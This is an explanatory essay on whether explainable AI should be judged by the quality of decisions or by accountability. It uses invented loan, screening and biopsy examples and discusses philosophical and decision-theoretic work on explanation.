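# Should Explainable AI Be Judged by Task Performance or by Accountable Decision Making?

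## What explainable AI does and two ways to judge it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods that show people why an AI system produced an output, such as a diagnosis, a ranking of job candidates or an estimate of whether somebody will repay a loan. People need these methods because they can rarely find the reason by inspecting the internal values of most current systems. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but a training procedure sets those values, and there may be millions of them, all depending on one another. Attempts to explain AI outputs began before the current kind of model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces them to the rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose builders tried to have them put their internal goals and strategies into words.

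Researchers disagree about what makes an explainable AI method successful. Some say it succeeds if people who see its explanations make better decisions. Others say it succeeds if it helps people justify, check and contest decisions, and identify who is accountable for them. The two views often lead to the same recommendations, which is partly why people treat them as one.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and it lends when the estimate is 0.60 or higher. One applicant's estimate is 0.56, so the bank refuses her. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

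A feature attribution explains an output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. LIME and SHAP are two widely used tools for producing one. For this applicant, the attribution might start from 0.72, the average estimate over past applicants, then subtract 0.11 for two late payments, 0.08 for existing debts of €14,000 and 0.03 for a short time in her present job, and add 0.06 for her income, giving 0.56. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. For this applicant, it might state that if her debts had been €9,000 instead of €14,000, the estimate would have been 0.61 and the bank would have lent.

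The applicant can use this in two ways. If the late payments belong to somebody else with a similar name, she can challenge the refusal as wrong and have the bank correct it, which is contestability. If the record is right, she can pay down her debts and apply again. This is recourse, the ability to get a different result later by changing one's own circumstances. Different people want different things from the same model. In *Explainability in Focus*, a seminar report on how to evaluate XAI, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) consider a hiring system. They judge attributions especially useful to hiring managers and watchdogs, who want to know whether the model relies on characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, and counterfactuals useful mainly to the job applicant.

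Both explanations of the loan are post-hoc, which means somebody produces them after the fact for a model that is not itself understandable. The bank could instead have used a scorecard that deducts points for each late payment and sets a pass mark. The list of points would then be the decision procedure itself, so there would be nothing to approximate.

The trouble with many post-hoc methods is that they only approximate the model. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around one decision and reports its weights. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare this to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. They borrow an example to show how a single weight per input can mislead. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If he is told it has three wings,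 he still thinks it is a bee, since it has probably lost one, but if he is told it has two, he may decide it is a fly. The effect of a change therefore depends on its size. He will call the creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, so the two inputs work together, and it is hard to say whether his belief rests on the legs, the wings or weakly on both. Debts and income plausibly interact in the same way in a loan model. The applicant's "0.08 for debts" may be accurate for cases close to her own but wrong for her neighbour's.

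This matters for both task performance and accountability. A loan officer who applies the weights to the next case may misjudge it, and a bank that gives them as its reasons may be citing factors that did not drive the decision.

### Judging an explanation by task performance

Task performance means how good the decisions are, usually measured by accuracy and sometimes by speed or expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out a detailed scheme for measuring it, which comes from the XAI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper starts from the hypothesis that a good explanation improves the user's mental model (their understanding of the system), which leads to appropriate trust and then to better work with the system.

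They measure that work at three places:

- **The primary task.** How many trials does the user complete successfully in a set time, or how many does she need before she reaches a set standard? The task might be sorting images or running a rescue operation.
- **The user.** How well can she predict what the AI will do, in ordinary cases and in odd ones? The researcher scores her predictions as hits, misses and false alarms.
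- **The work system**, meaning human and machine together. Here the measures include controllability (how far the human can bring about an intended result), correctability (how easily the user can put the machine's output right), productivity against current practice, and whether prospective users adopt the system at all.

One comparison they suggest is to run the same system with its explanation function hobbled, which isolates what the explanation adds.

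At the bank, the user in this scheme is the loan officer. Correctability comes closest to the concerns of the rival view, but the officer does the correcting, and none of the measures involves the applicant. The scheme also leaves open how good is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a 90 per cent success rate would be a miracle in spinal surgery, while a carpal tunnel surgeon who fell below it might be in trouble. "Metrics come from policy," they write, using "metric" to mean the threshold that someone sets on a measurement scale.

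Later work has added measures of how people use an AI system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Stumpf and colleagues sketch an experiment that would distinguish the two. A nurse first decides alone which of ten patients should get the one free intensive-care bed. She then sees the AI's ranking, with or without an explanation, and decides again. The AI would be right in about 80 per cent of cases, so she would have errors to catch. The best result is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.

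### Judging it by accountability

People often use "accountability" loosely to cover transparency, integrity and good government generally. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) calls the result "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines accountability more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

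In the loan case, the actor is the bank, or the officer within it, and the forum might be an internal appeals panel, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. First, the bank tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges, after which the bank may be fined or publicly rebuked, or the forum may block or amend the decision. Consequences need not follow every time, but they must be possible. Without that possibility, the bank would only be supplying information about its decision rather than answering for it.

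Bovens uses the definition to distinguish accountability from transparency, participation and control. A bank that published its model's entire code would be transparent but not accountable, because no particular body would be examining its conduct. Consulting customers before the model goes live is participation, and giving the officers strict instructions is control. Accountability comes after the conduct, although an actor who expects questions will often behave better beforehand. The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places accountability mainly after the fact, even where forums monitor conduct as it happens.

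On this definition, an XAI method can never make a decision accountable by itself. It supplies only part of what the bank owes at the first stage. The attribution identifies late payments as the cause of a 0.11 drop. To justify the refusal, someone at the bank must also argue that it is fair for a lender to count late payments, and to count them that heavily. Mueller and colleagues report a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Sometimes an algorithm is secret or too complex for a layperson, and XAI may help with the complexity. In other cases, people understand how the algorithm works but want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code, which no attribution score can tell them.

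### Trust and acceptance are different things

Trust often stands in for accountability in discussions of XAI, perhaps because a questionnaire can measure it. On the trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a revision of the DARPA measures, users rate their agreement that they feel confident in the tool and that they like using it for decision making. A loan officer could agree strongly with both statements even if the bank discarded every complaint unread. Warranted trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is, is preferable to trust that comes from persuasion. But even warranted trust differs from accountability, because trust is an attitude and accountability is an arrangement between parties. Accountability can also reduce trust, since a working appeals procedure exposes errors, and people who see errors may trust the system less.

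Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes how students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam results partly based on their schools' past performance, which favored rich schools. The students understood the algorithm and protested in cities around the country.

A second stand-in is institutional acceptance, which means that managers approve a system and staff use it. Hoffman and colleagues call ease of adoption perhaps "the most powerful and direct way" to evaluate a work system with XAI, and recall that the builders of early medical systems added explanations because doctors would not accept unexplained diagnoses. They also concede that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations, which seems a serious weakness in the measure. In Bovens's terms, an executive who approves a lending model in advance exercises control. She becomes a forum only if she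 can later call for an account of what the model's users did with it.

### Levels of testing and kinds of goal

How closely a test should resemble real use is a separate question from what it should measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

1. **Application-grounded** evaluation uses real people on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
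2. **Human-grounded** evaluation uses real people on a simplified task, often laypeople who cost less to recruit. The researcher might show them an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, or ask what would have to change for the output to change.
3. **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for explanation quality, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions, and scores methods on that. Such a score means little unless earlier human studies have validated the stand-in.

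The first level is broader than the performance view. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, an explanation can pass because it helps people find errors or discriminate less. One of the test collections they imagine would contain cases of discrimination in lending, with a lawyer as the user. An appeals panel deciding a complaint would also count, since it is a group of real people doing a real task. The three levels don't specify which task to choose.

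Their account of why explanations are needed is relevant to the choice. They see little need for explanations where errors have no significant consequences or where long use has validated the system, and they give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. The need arises from what they call incompleteness, when the problem as specified leaves out part of the goal. A bank may want a fair classifier but be unable to define fairness in a form that training can optimise. An accuracy score would then leave out fairness too, since it measures success only at the goal the bank specified.

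Different professions assign different goals to XAI. In the Brookings article, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the goals in three documents: an engineering survey published by the IEEE, an overview of DARPA's programme, and a policy briefing by the Royal Society.

| | Engineering | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for XAI | Ensure efficacy; improve control; improve performance; discover information | Explain the rationale; show strengths and weaknesses; inform expectations; help people and machines cooperate | Promote trust; protect against bias; follow regulations and policies; enable human agency |
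| Whose input counts | Engineers | Users | Wider communities as well |

Task performance fits well in the first two columns. Accountability belongs mostly in the third, but it fits only loosely, because the governance list starts with trust and doesn't include a forum that can impose consequences. A regulator could meet all four goals and still leave the refused applicant with nobody to complain to.

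### A thousand loans

A second invented example shows that the two criteria can give very different results on the same facts. A bank decides 1,000 loan applications, and a decision is correct if it is the one the bank's own rules require on the true facts. Officers get 850 decisions right with or without explanations, so a researcher who scores their accuracy finds no effect. Some applicants then appeal. Appeals correct only 10 of the 150 errors when applicants have no explanations and so little basis for a challenge, but 60 when explanations show them which entries in their files counted against them.

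| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the officer decides | 850 | 850 |
| Errors corrected on appeal | 10 | 60 |
| Correct in the end | 860 | 910 |

The example assumes that no appeal overturns a correct decision. In general, the final number of correct decisions is the initial number, plus the errors that appeals correct, minus the correct decisions that they overturn. If explanations also helped 50 people overturn correct refusals, the final figure would fall back to 860 and the advantage would disappear. An advocate of accountability who counts only the errors that appeals correct therefore makes much the same mistake as the researcher who stops at 850.

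A defender of task performance can accept all this and reply that the researcher measured too early. If the researcher scores the decisions after the appeals, explanations produce a gain of five percentage points, which is also a performance result. The defender is right, so that part of the dispute is only about when to measure.

Another part is who benefits. Hardly anyone appeals against a loan approval, so the errors that get corrected are wrongful refusals, which harm applicants. A bank that tracks only losses on the loans it first approved would see no change. The problem is worse with real data because, as Stumpf and colleagues observe, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank may discover a wrongful refusal only when somebody complains, whereas it finds out about bad approvals in the ordinary course of business.

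Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed to measure late and to count the applicants. Many of the 850 correct decisions are refusals, and on the accountability view the refused applicants could also ask for a justification, even though it would not change the result. The bank might also reach 910 by quietly reversing any refusal that drew a well-documented complaint, without justifying its conduct to anyone.

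In the opposite case, also invented, a different display raises the number of correct decisions from 850 to 900. It shows each attribution as a pattern of coloured bars, and after some months the officers have learned that the model tends to be wrong when the bars look scattered. They overrule it in those cases and are usually right. If the model alone gets 850 right and the officers alone get 820, this is complementary performance. Then a refused applicant appeals, and the panel asks the officer for his reason. He can say only that the bars looked normal, so he followed the model. Neither he, his manager nor the firm that built the display can connect the look of the bars to anything about the applicant.

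People can perform a task well without understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues cite older research in which operators ran a simulated industrial process well, although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect. The 2023 revision therefore treats whether good performance indicates a good mental model as an open empirical question.

The second bank also risks a responsibility gap, where an AI system contributes to harm and no person seems to be the right one to hold responsible. Bovens describes an older version of this difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. One remedy he lists is to hold the organisation itself to account. A court could do that here by ordering the bank to pay. The bank would then face a consequence, but the applicant would still have no justification for its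 decision.

Detecting this failure requires measuring something other than accuracy. For audits of a system's fairness or safety, Stumpf and colleagues treat performance and reliance as irrelevant. They ask whether the auditor understands the system, whether explanations match the model's real process (fidelity), whether similar cases get similar explanations (stability), and how many cases the explanations cover. They also include the auditor's self-reported trust, which is an odd choice because an auditor who trusts a system may have missed its faults. Their list is based on the judgement of seminar participants, not on an experiment. Applying it would still reveal what the accuracy score misses at the second bank, where the officers made 900 correct decisions but would fail a test of understanding.

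## Philosophical arguments about outcomes and procedures

The officers at the second bank decided most applications correctly but could not say why. Some philosophers would find that acceptable. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a debate in medicine between people who want an explanation of each decision and people who think accuracy and reliability are enough. Those who think accuracy is enough argue from outcomes, while their opponents mostly argue from procedure, meaning what an institution owes the people it decides about even when it decides correctly. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that someone who cares only about outcomes should often want explanations too.

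### The argument from outcomes

In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. A procedure for making decisions is justified if it reaches the right outcome often enough.
2. A more accurate AI system leads to the right outcome more often.
3. The most accurate system available is sometimes one that nobody can explain.
4. So a rule that every system must be explainable will sometimes make outcomes worse, and institutions should not adopt it.

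Buijsman attributes the opening premise to the argument's defenders, though none of them states it in those words. Buijsman also connects it to what the political philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. The usual example is a criminal trial, which should convict the guilty and release the innocent, but no trial procedure does this every time. On Buijsman's reading of Rawls, the procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and it should include defence lawyers and impartial judges because they help it do so. A verdict is then justified because the court consistently followed a just procedure, even if the verdict is wrong.

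On this view, the applicant who was refused a loan could ask only whether the bank's procedure is accurate enough and whether the staff applied it to her as they do to everyone else. If both are true, the refusal is justified even if she would have repaid, and the bank need not tell her why the model gave her 0.56.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should choose an AI system the way they should choose a drug, by testing whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Meanwhile, treatments with a convincing theory behind them have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London argues that when doctors poorly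 understand the causes of a disease, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He also sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard than doctors, who often cannot fully explain their own judgements.

The comparison between opaque AI systems and drugs is weaker than it looks. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that a doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribes it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms and trials support its use. An AI system that recommends lithium does part of the doctor's job, so it should be compared with the doctor rather than with the drug. London could reply that the doctor's explanation rests mostly on a track record, and that a well-tested system has one too. But the doctor can also explain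 which of the patient's symptoms made that record relevant to him, which an opaque system does not do.

London's point about equal standards is harder to dismiss, though it can support a conclusion he does not draw. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis", which holds that there is no special reason to demand explanations from machines. On this view, people have a general moral right to an explanation when a choice significantly affects them and they do not understand it, whoever or whatever made the choice. If so, a doctor who cannot explain her judgement is failing to meet the standard, and her failure is no reason to hold machines to a lower one.

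### Believing an output and acting on it

London's argument requires an account of why people are justified in believing a system they cannot inspect. Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer one in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, which they call computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their hypothetical example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in trusting the dose because the system is reliable, without following its calculations. They write that their approach "makes no attempts to solve" the opacity itself.

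Evidence of reliability comes largely from outside the model. Developers compare its solutions with known ones and its outputs with experimental data. They also check whether a result reflects something real or only a simplification in the model, and how earlier implementations have fared. Experts also have to judge the system, and Buijsman notes that a good test score is not enough. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test, but it would still count as unreliable because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality.

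Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot remove the opacity. Suppose a tool, P, describes the workings of a black box, A. A doctor who reads the description needs a reason to think it matches A, since P may ignore relevant variables or group cases in a misleading way. If she checks P with another tool, she needs a reason to trust that tool too. In his 2023 chapter, Buijsman replies that this regress does not threaten every method. A counterfactual explanation, for example, reveals only a little about the model, but it correctly identifies a change that alters the output. In the loan case, the bank can check this by entering debts of €9,000 and running the model again. The regress is a much better objection to LIME and other approximations.

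Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its output, but they say explicitly that this is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One cautious doctor might give antibiotics at once. Another, equally cautious, might wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Even if the algorithm is perfectly reliable and both doctors accept its output, they still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to deliberate and to answer for their choices. They think doctors can do this without understanding the algorithm, just as they already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose inner workings they could not fully explain. In *We might be afraid of black-box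 algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of these arguments but think the same gap between justified belief and justified action gives reasons for fear.

This gap matters to the debate between task performance and accountability because computational reliabilism concerns whether someone may believe a result, while the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability asks why an actor did something. A bank could have excellent grounds for believing that an applicant's chance of repaying is 0.56 and still owe her a reason for setting the threshold at 0.60.

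According to Buijsman, Krishnan (2020) examines three reasons for requiring explanations and finds none of them compelling. One is that decision makers need a justification for their beliefs. Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Another is that explanations expose discrimination. She answers that the distribution of outcomes is enough to expose it, and that techniques exist for correcting bias in models nobody can explain.

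Checking outcomes can reveal some kinds of discrimination. If a bank refuses 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men with similar finances, an auditor can see the difference without knowing how the model works. But without repayment records for the people refused, it is harder to find out whether the bank wrongly refuses women more often. A woman also can't tell from a difference between groups whether discrimination affected her own application.

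Krishnan still has to explain how people should reconcile their own judgement with the machine's when the two differ. She suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough. Buijsman doubts this, because showing people how important each feature was has mostly failed to improve their decisions in experiments. This finding is also a problem for his own argument, as explained below.

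The argument from outcomes gives a reason to prefer opaque models only where they are more accurate than explainable ones. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy, so even someone who accepts the argument should be careful about how often it applies.

### What institutions owe when the outcomes are the same

Suppose two banks make the same decisions about the same applicants, with the same errors before and after any appeals, but one gives reasons and the other gives only results. According to the argument from outcomes, the two banks are equally good. Someone defending a procedural argument has to explain what is wrong with the bank that gives only results.

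*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) is the most developed attempt. It opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. It then turns to Washington, D.C., where in 2009 the city introduced a complex, proprietary model to score schoolteachers' performance and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

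Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may choose to do. A limit qualifies only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives do, and comes at a tolerable cost. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers a person's ability to:

- represent her interests and values to the people who make the rules;
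- plan her conduct so as to meet the rules and reach her own goals;
- hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

She argues that this interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, because some people in them hold power over others' prospects and know things the others do not.

The silent bank would therefore owe its applicants two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, such as "we count late payments because people who have missed payments default more often". A causal explanation describes what people would generally have to do to get the result they want. It is about what makes people in general likely to repay, so it differs from a counterfactual about one model's output.

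Kyle Behm's case, which Vredenburgh discusses, suggests why people need reasons for a decision and not just evidence that something may have gone wrong. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified and received only rejections. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have had a lawyer in the family and would not have known there was anything to complain about. The case suggests that a bare feature attribution, which justifies nothing by itself, is a poor fit for the right to explanation.

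According to Vredenburgh, institutions can keep using a complex algorithm to make decisions and explain those decisions through simpler, high-level rules that approximate it. This keeps the drawbacks of requiring explanations tolerable, but it is the weakest part of her argument. An approximation may be false for the applicant who asks for an explanation, and she says herself that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who receive them.

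Three other philosophers, all of whom Buijsman discusses, would object to the bank that gives no explanation on different grounds. Vaassen (2022) bases his objection on autonomy, arguing that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. An applicant who doesn't know what counted against her cannot plan around it. This is partly a point about outcomes, since people who can plan are probably better off, but the benefit goes to the applicant and may not show up in the bank's accuracy.

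Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones, and that in a democracy those who exercise power must follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority. He would demand explanations even from a bank that used its model for the common good, because applicants would otherwise have no check on the bank's power over them.

Chan (2023) compares two patients who receive the same correct diagnosis and treatment, but only one has a doctor who can explain either. Chan holds that the other doctor has failed to respect her patient's dignity and autonomy, since the patient cannot properly take part in the decision. Durán and Jongsma would accept part of this, since they think doctors must be able to discuss what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, but they deny that this requires explaining the algorithm. In their view, a system that offers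 only one treatment threatens a patient's choice, whether or not anyone understands how the system works.

These arguments might justify something less than an explanation of each decision. Buijsman describes proposals under which an institution would publish a system's goals, how its designers translated those goals into specifications, and how well it performs, including its biases. A decision subject could use this information to protest against the system as a whole, but not to show that the decision about her was badly reasoned, which can happen even when the system is acceptable overall. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to a summary by MINT, the research group with which both are affiliated, they grant that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible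 or poorly targeted.

### Why someone who cares only about outcomes may want explanations

Buijsman accepts the procedural arguments, but his main contribution is to challenge the argument from outcomes on its own terms. He questions the assumption that a more accurate system leads to better outcomes. In high-stakes settings, an AI system usually advises a person who makes the final decision, and Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored good advice and others in which they followed bad advice.

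A better model can lead to worse decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank's model correctly judges 850 of 1,000 applications. Officers catch 60 of its 150 errors but wrongly overrule it 30 times, so 880 final decisions are correct. The bank then adopts a model that correctly judges 870, and the officers become less vigilant. They wrongly overrule the new model only 10 times, but they also catch only 10 of its 130 errors, so 870 final decisions are correct, 10 fewer than before.

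Buijsman thinks good explanations would help here because they make an output easier to check. An officer who sees which factors the model relied on has a reason to follow the output if they are sensible and to disregard it if they are irrelevant. He adds that giving and following explanations takes a lot of mental effort, and that people probably wouldn't bother if it did not improve their joint decisions. That inference is weak, since people may also explain themselves to protect their reputations or because others feel entitled to an explanation. Neither motive would show that explanations make decisions more accurate.

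His other argument concerns what happens after the decision. An applicant only needs to know what data the bank used to dispute a factual error, such as a late payment that belongs to somebody else. But she may accept the facts and dispute the reasoning. For example, the model might count a short time in a job against her even though she moved for a promotion. She cannot object to this inference unless she knows that the model made it.

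Correcting an inference can be worth far more than correcting one decision. If this inference causes 20 wrongful refusals in every thousand applications, an appeal that leads the bank to repair the model, rather than just reverse one refusal, could prevent 20 wrongful refusals in every thousand later applications. A test of accuracy on the day the bank introduces the model would not measure this difference.

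Buijsman considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer (2021) that might let applicants challenge the reasoning behind a decision without an explanation. The applicant suggests a different boundary between acceptance and refusal, and the two boundaries are then tested. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's current boundary lies. He adds that one can always find another model that would accept the applicant, but that this alone is no reason to switch to it.

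Developers can sometimes diagnose an error without an explanation. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the shape and colour made the cause easy to guess. Subtler errors are harder to trace. Buijsman hopes explanations would allow more targeted repairs, but he admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to change a model's behaviour besides retraining it. Newer methods that isolate the parts of a network that produce a given output offer some promise, although changing those parts can have unintended effects.

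### How far the argument reaches

Buijsman concedes the main limit of his argument: if an opaque system still leads to better results despite problems with reliance and correction, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He has shown that a high accuracy score is not enough to justify using an opaque system, and that its defenders need evidence about final decisions over time, but he has not shown that good outcomes require explainability. London could accept the need for such evidence without changing his position much, because testing whether a drug works already means looking at what happens to patients.

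The evidence about explanations is a bigger difficulty. Buijsman reports that showing people feature scores or counterfactuals has done little or nothing to improve their reliance on AI systems or their overall performance. He interprets this as a failure of the explanations, since participants also became no better at predicting what the system would do. This suggests that they had not come to understand the system, so the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. A few studies did find less overreliance and better performance when researchers designed explanations to make the system's answers easier to check.

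This reading is plausible, but if present methods don't produce understanding, someone who cares about outcomes has a reason to fund better methods and much less reason to require the existing ones. The reading could also make the claim impossible to refute, if every explanation that fails to help is dismissed as not a real explanation. Researchers can avoid this by measuring understanding separately from whether decisions improve. If people learned to predict a system well and their decisions still did not improve, Buijsman's argument about reliance would be much weaker, although his argument about correcting errors afterwards might still hold.

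### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Because current methods fall short, a strict requirement to explain every model would rule out many useful systems in high-stakes settings. Buijsman avoids this by requiring an explanation of the final decision. Institutions can meet that requirement with an opaque model if they keep its output at some distance from the decision. He gives three examples:

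- **Sepsis.** The system suggests diagnoses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Clinicians run the tests and make the diagnosis, which they can explain from the test results.
- **Breast cancer screening.** A radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently, and if either flags it, the patient goes for further tests. The system does not influence the radiologist's reading, and the final diagnosis does not depend on it.
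- **Insurance claims.** The system pays high-scoring claims automatically. An employee examines every other claim without AI assistance and can explain any rejection.

A lender could copy the insurer by having the model approve the safest applications and send the rest, including the one that scored 0.56, to an officer who does not see the score. If the officer refused the applicant, the reasons would be the officer's own.

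These designs move the opacity to places where it may do less harm, but they do not remove it. Clinicians can explain the sepsis diagnosis from the tests they ran, but perhaps not why the system never suggested a test that would have found something else. Buijsman's answer depends on clinicians remaining skilled enough to notice the missing test. When only the AI system flags a woman for further tests, nobody can tell her why. Buijsman also says that the insurer's approved claims need no accountability. Successful claimants will not complain, but other customers pay for wrong approvals through their premiums, and a regulator might well ask about them.

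The insurer's design can also reduce accuracy. If officers working alone judge the difficult applications less well than the model would, the bank gets explainable refusals but makes more mistakes. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on why accountability matters.

### Accountability as a means or for its own sake

Buijsman's argument from outcomes treats accountability as mattering only because it leads to more correct decisions. If that is right, accountability does not compete with task performance, as long as researchers measure performance late enough to include appeals and repairs. An explanation is then worth keeping only if it helps people find errors.

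If accountability also matters for its own sake, the two criteria can conflict. Suppose that, after every check and correction, an opaque screening system misses 10 of every 1,000 cancers and an explainable one misses 14. Anyone who values accountability only as a means to accuracy must choose the opaque system. Those who also value it for its own sake have to decide whether explainable results are worth four more missed cancers per 1,000. Most people would probably say no, though they might answer differently about a court that could convict slightly more accurately by refusing to hear defendants. Buijsman quotes the legal philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie (2018), who hold that defendants must have an opportunity to be heard "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result".

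Vredenburgh seems to hold an intermediate position. She values explanations as a means to a person's ability to speak for herself and plan her life, which a bank could damage even if all its decisions were correct. But her right to explanation exists only if nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes, and patients with missed cancers would have a strong ground for rejecting it. It is therefore important to her argument that institutions can keep their complex models. Buijsman's designs serve the same purpose in his argument, since both try to avoid a choice between accuracy and explanation.

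If people value the opportunity to be heard for its own sake, measuring accuracy cannot show that it is worthless. But experiments could show that a particular explanation fails to provide that opportunity. If refused applicants read the bank's explanation and still cannot tell what they might object to, the explanation fails by Vredenburgh's standard, however accurate the bank's decisions are.

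## Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure an explanation's worth by how much it improves somebody's decisions, which is the task-performance view in formal terms. If doctors who see an explanation decide no better than doctors who don't, the explanation may be poor, or the patients' files may contain too little useful information for any explanation to help. Their paper, *Explanations are a Means to an End*, uses statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to tell these cases apart. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

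### Setting up the decision

Guo and colleagues begin by describing the decision itself. The description has five parts:

- the **actions** open to the decision maker;
- the possible **states** of the world, one of which is true, though she doesn't know which;
- a **utility function**, which gives a score to every pairing of an action with a state;
- a **prior**, the probability of each state before she knows anything about the case;
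- the **signals** she sees before choosing, which are the features of the case (X), the model's output (Ŷ) and the explanation (Z).

Any calculation also requires knowing how often each signal occurs together with each state, which researchers estimate from past cases with known outcomes.

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor must decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. The numbers used here are invented. The disease is present in 30 per cent of patients. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way. The doctor can look for a certain finding on the X-ray. It appears in 40 per cent of patients, and 65 per cent of those patients have the disease.

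Out of 300 patients, then, 120 have the finding and 78 of them are ill. The other 180 don't have it, and only 12 of them are ill. Four ways of deciding give these scores:

| Who gets a biopsy | Number of biopsies | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Everybody | 300 | 90 | 0.30 |
| Everyone with the finding | 120 | 168 | 0.56 |
| Two in three of those with the finding | 80 | 162 | 0.54 |

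A doctor who knew only the prior would have to treat all patients alike, and her best choice would be to biopsy nobody. That gives the baseline, 0.50. An ideal agent, who knows exactly how the finding and the disease go together, would biopsy everyone with the finding and nobody else. That gives the benchmark, 0.56. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the state and *u* for the utility:

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] \qquad\qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Big]$$

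The formulas differ in where the maximum appears. In the baseline, the agent picks one action for all patients, whereas in the benchmark it picks the best action for each patient before averaging the results. Nobody who sees the same information can beat the benchmark on average.

Guo and colleagues call the difference, here 0.06, the theoretical value of explanation. The name is slightly misleading because the number depends only on the decision and what the file contains, so it is the same for every explanation. They see this as an advantage because researchers can check whether the task leaves room for improvement before recruiting anyone. If the attainable gain were 0.001, researchers who found no effect would learn almost nothing about the explanation.

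The gain also depends on the payoffs. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.7, a 65 per cent chance of disease would no longer justify a biopsy, so the finding would not change any decision and the attainable gain would be zero. Where people disagree about how bad each error is, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of payoffs and using the worst case. A bank and its applicants, for example, would probably disagree about how bad a wrongful refusal is.

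They also estimate the gain from real data, using the MIMIC collections of hospital records and chest X-rays. The state is whether the patient has heart dysfunction, which they infer from blood tests, and the biopsy is hypothetical. With the same payoff of 0.5 for leaving the patient alone, the attainable gain is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They then calculate how much the ideal agent would gain from seeing only an explanation. Showing it a similar past case helped more than showing it LIME or SHAP scores, but a doctor who relied on any of these explanations alone would miss most of the useful information in the patient's file.

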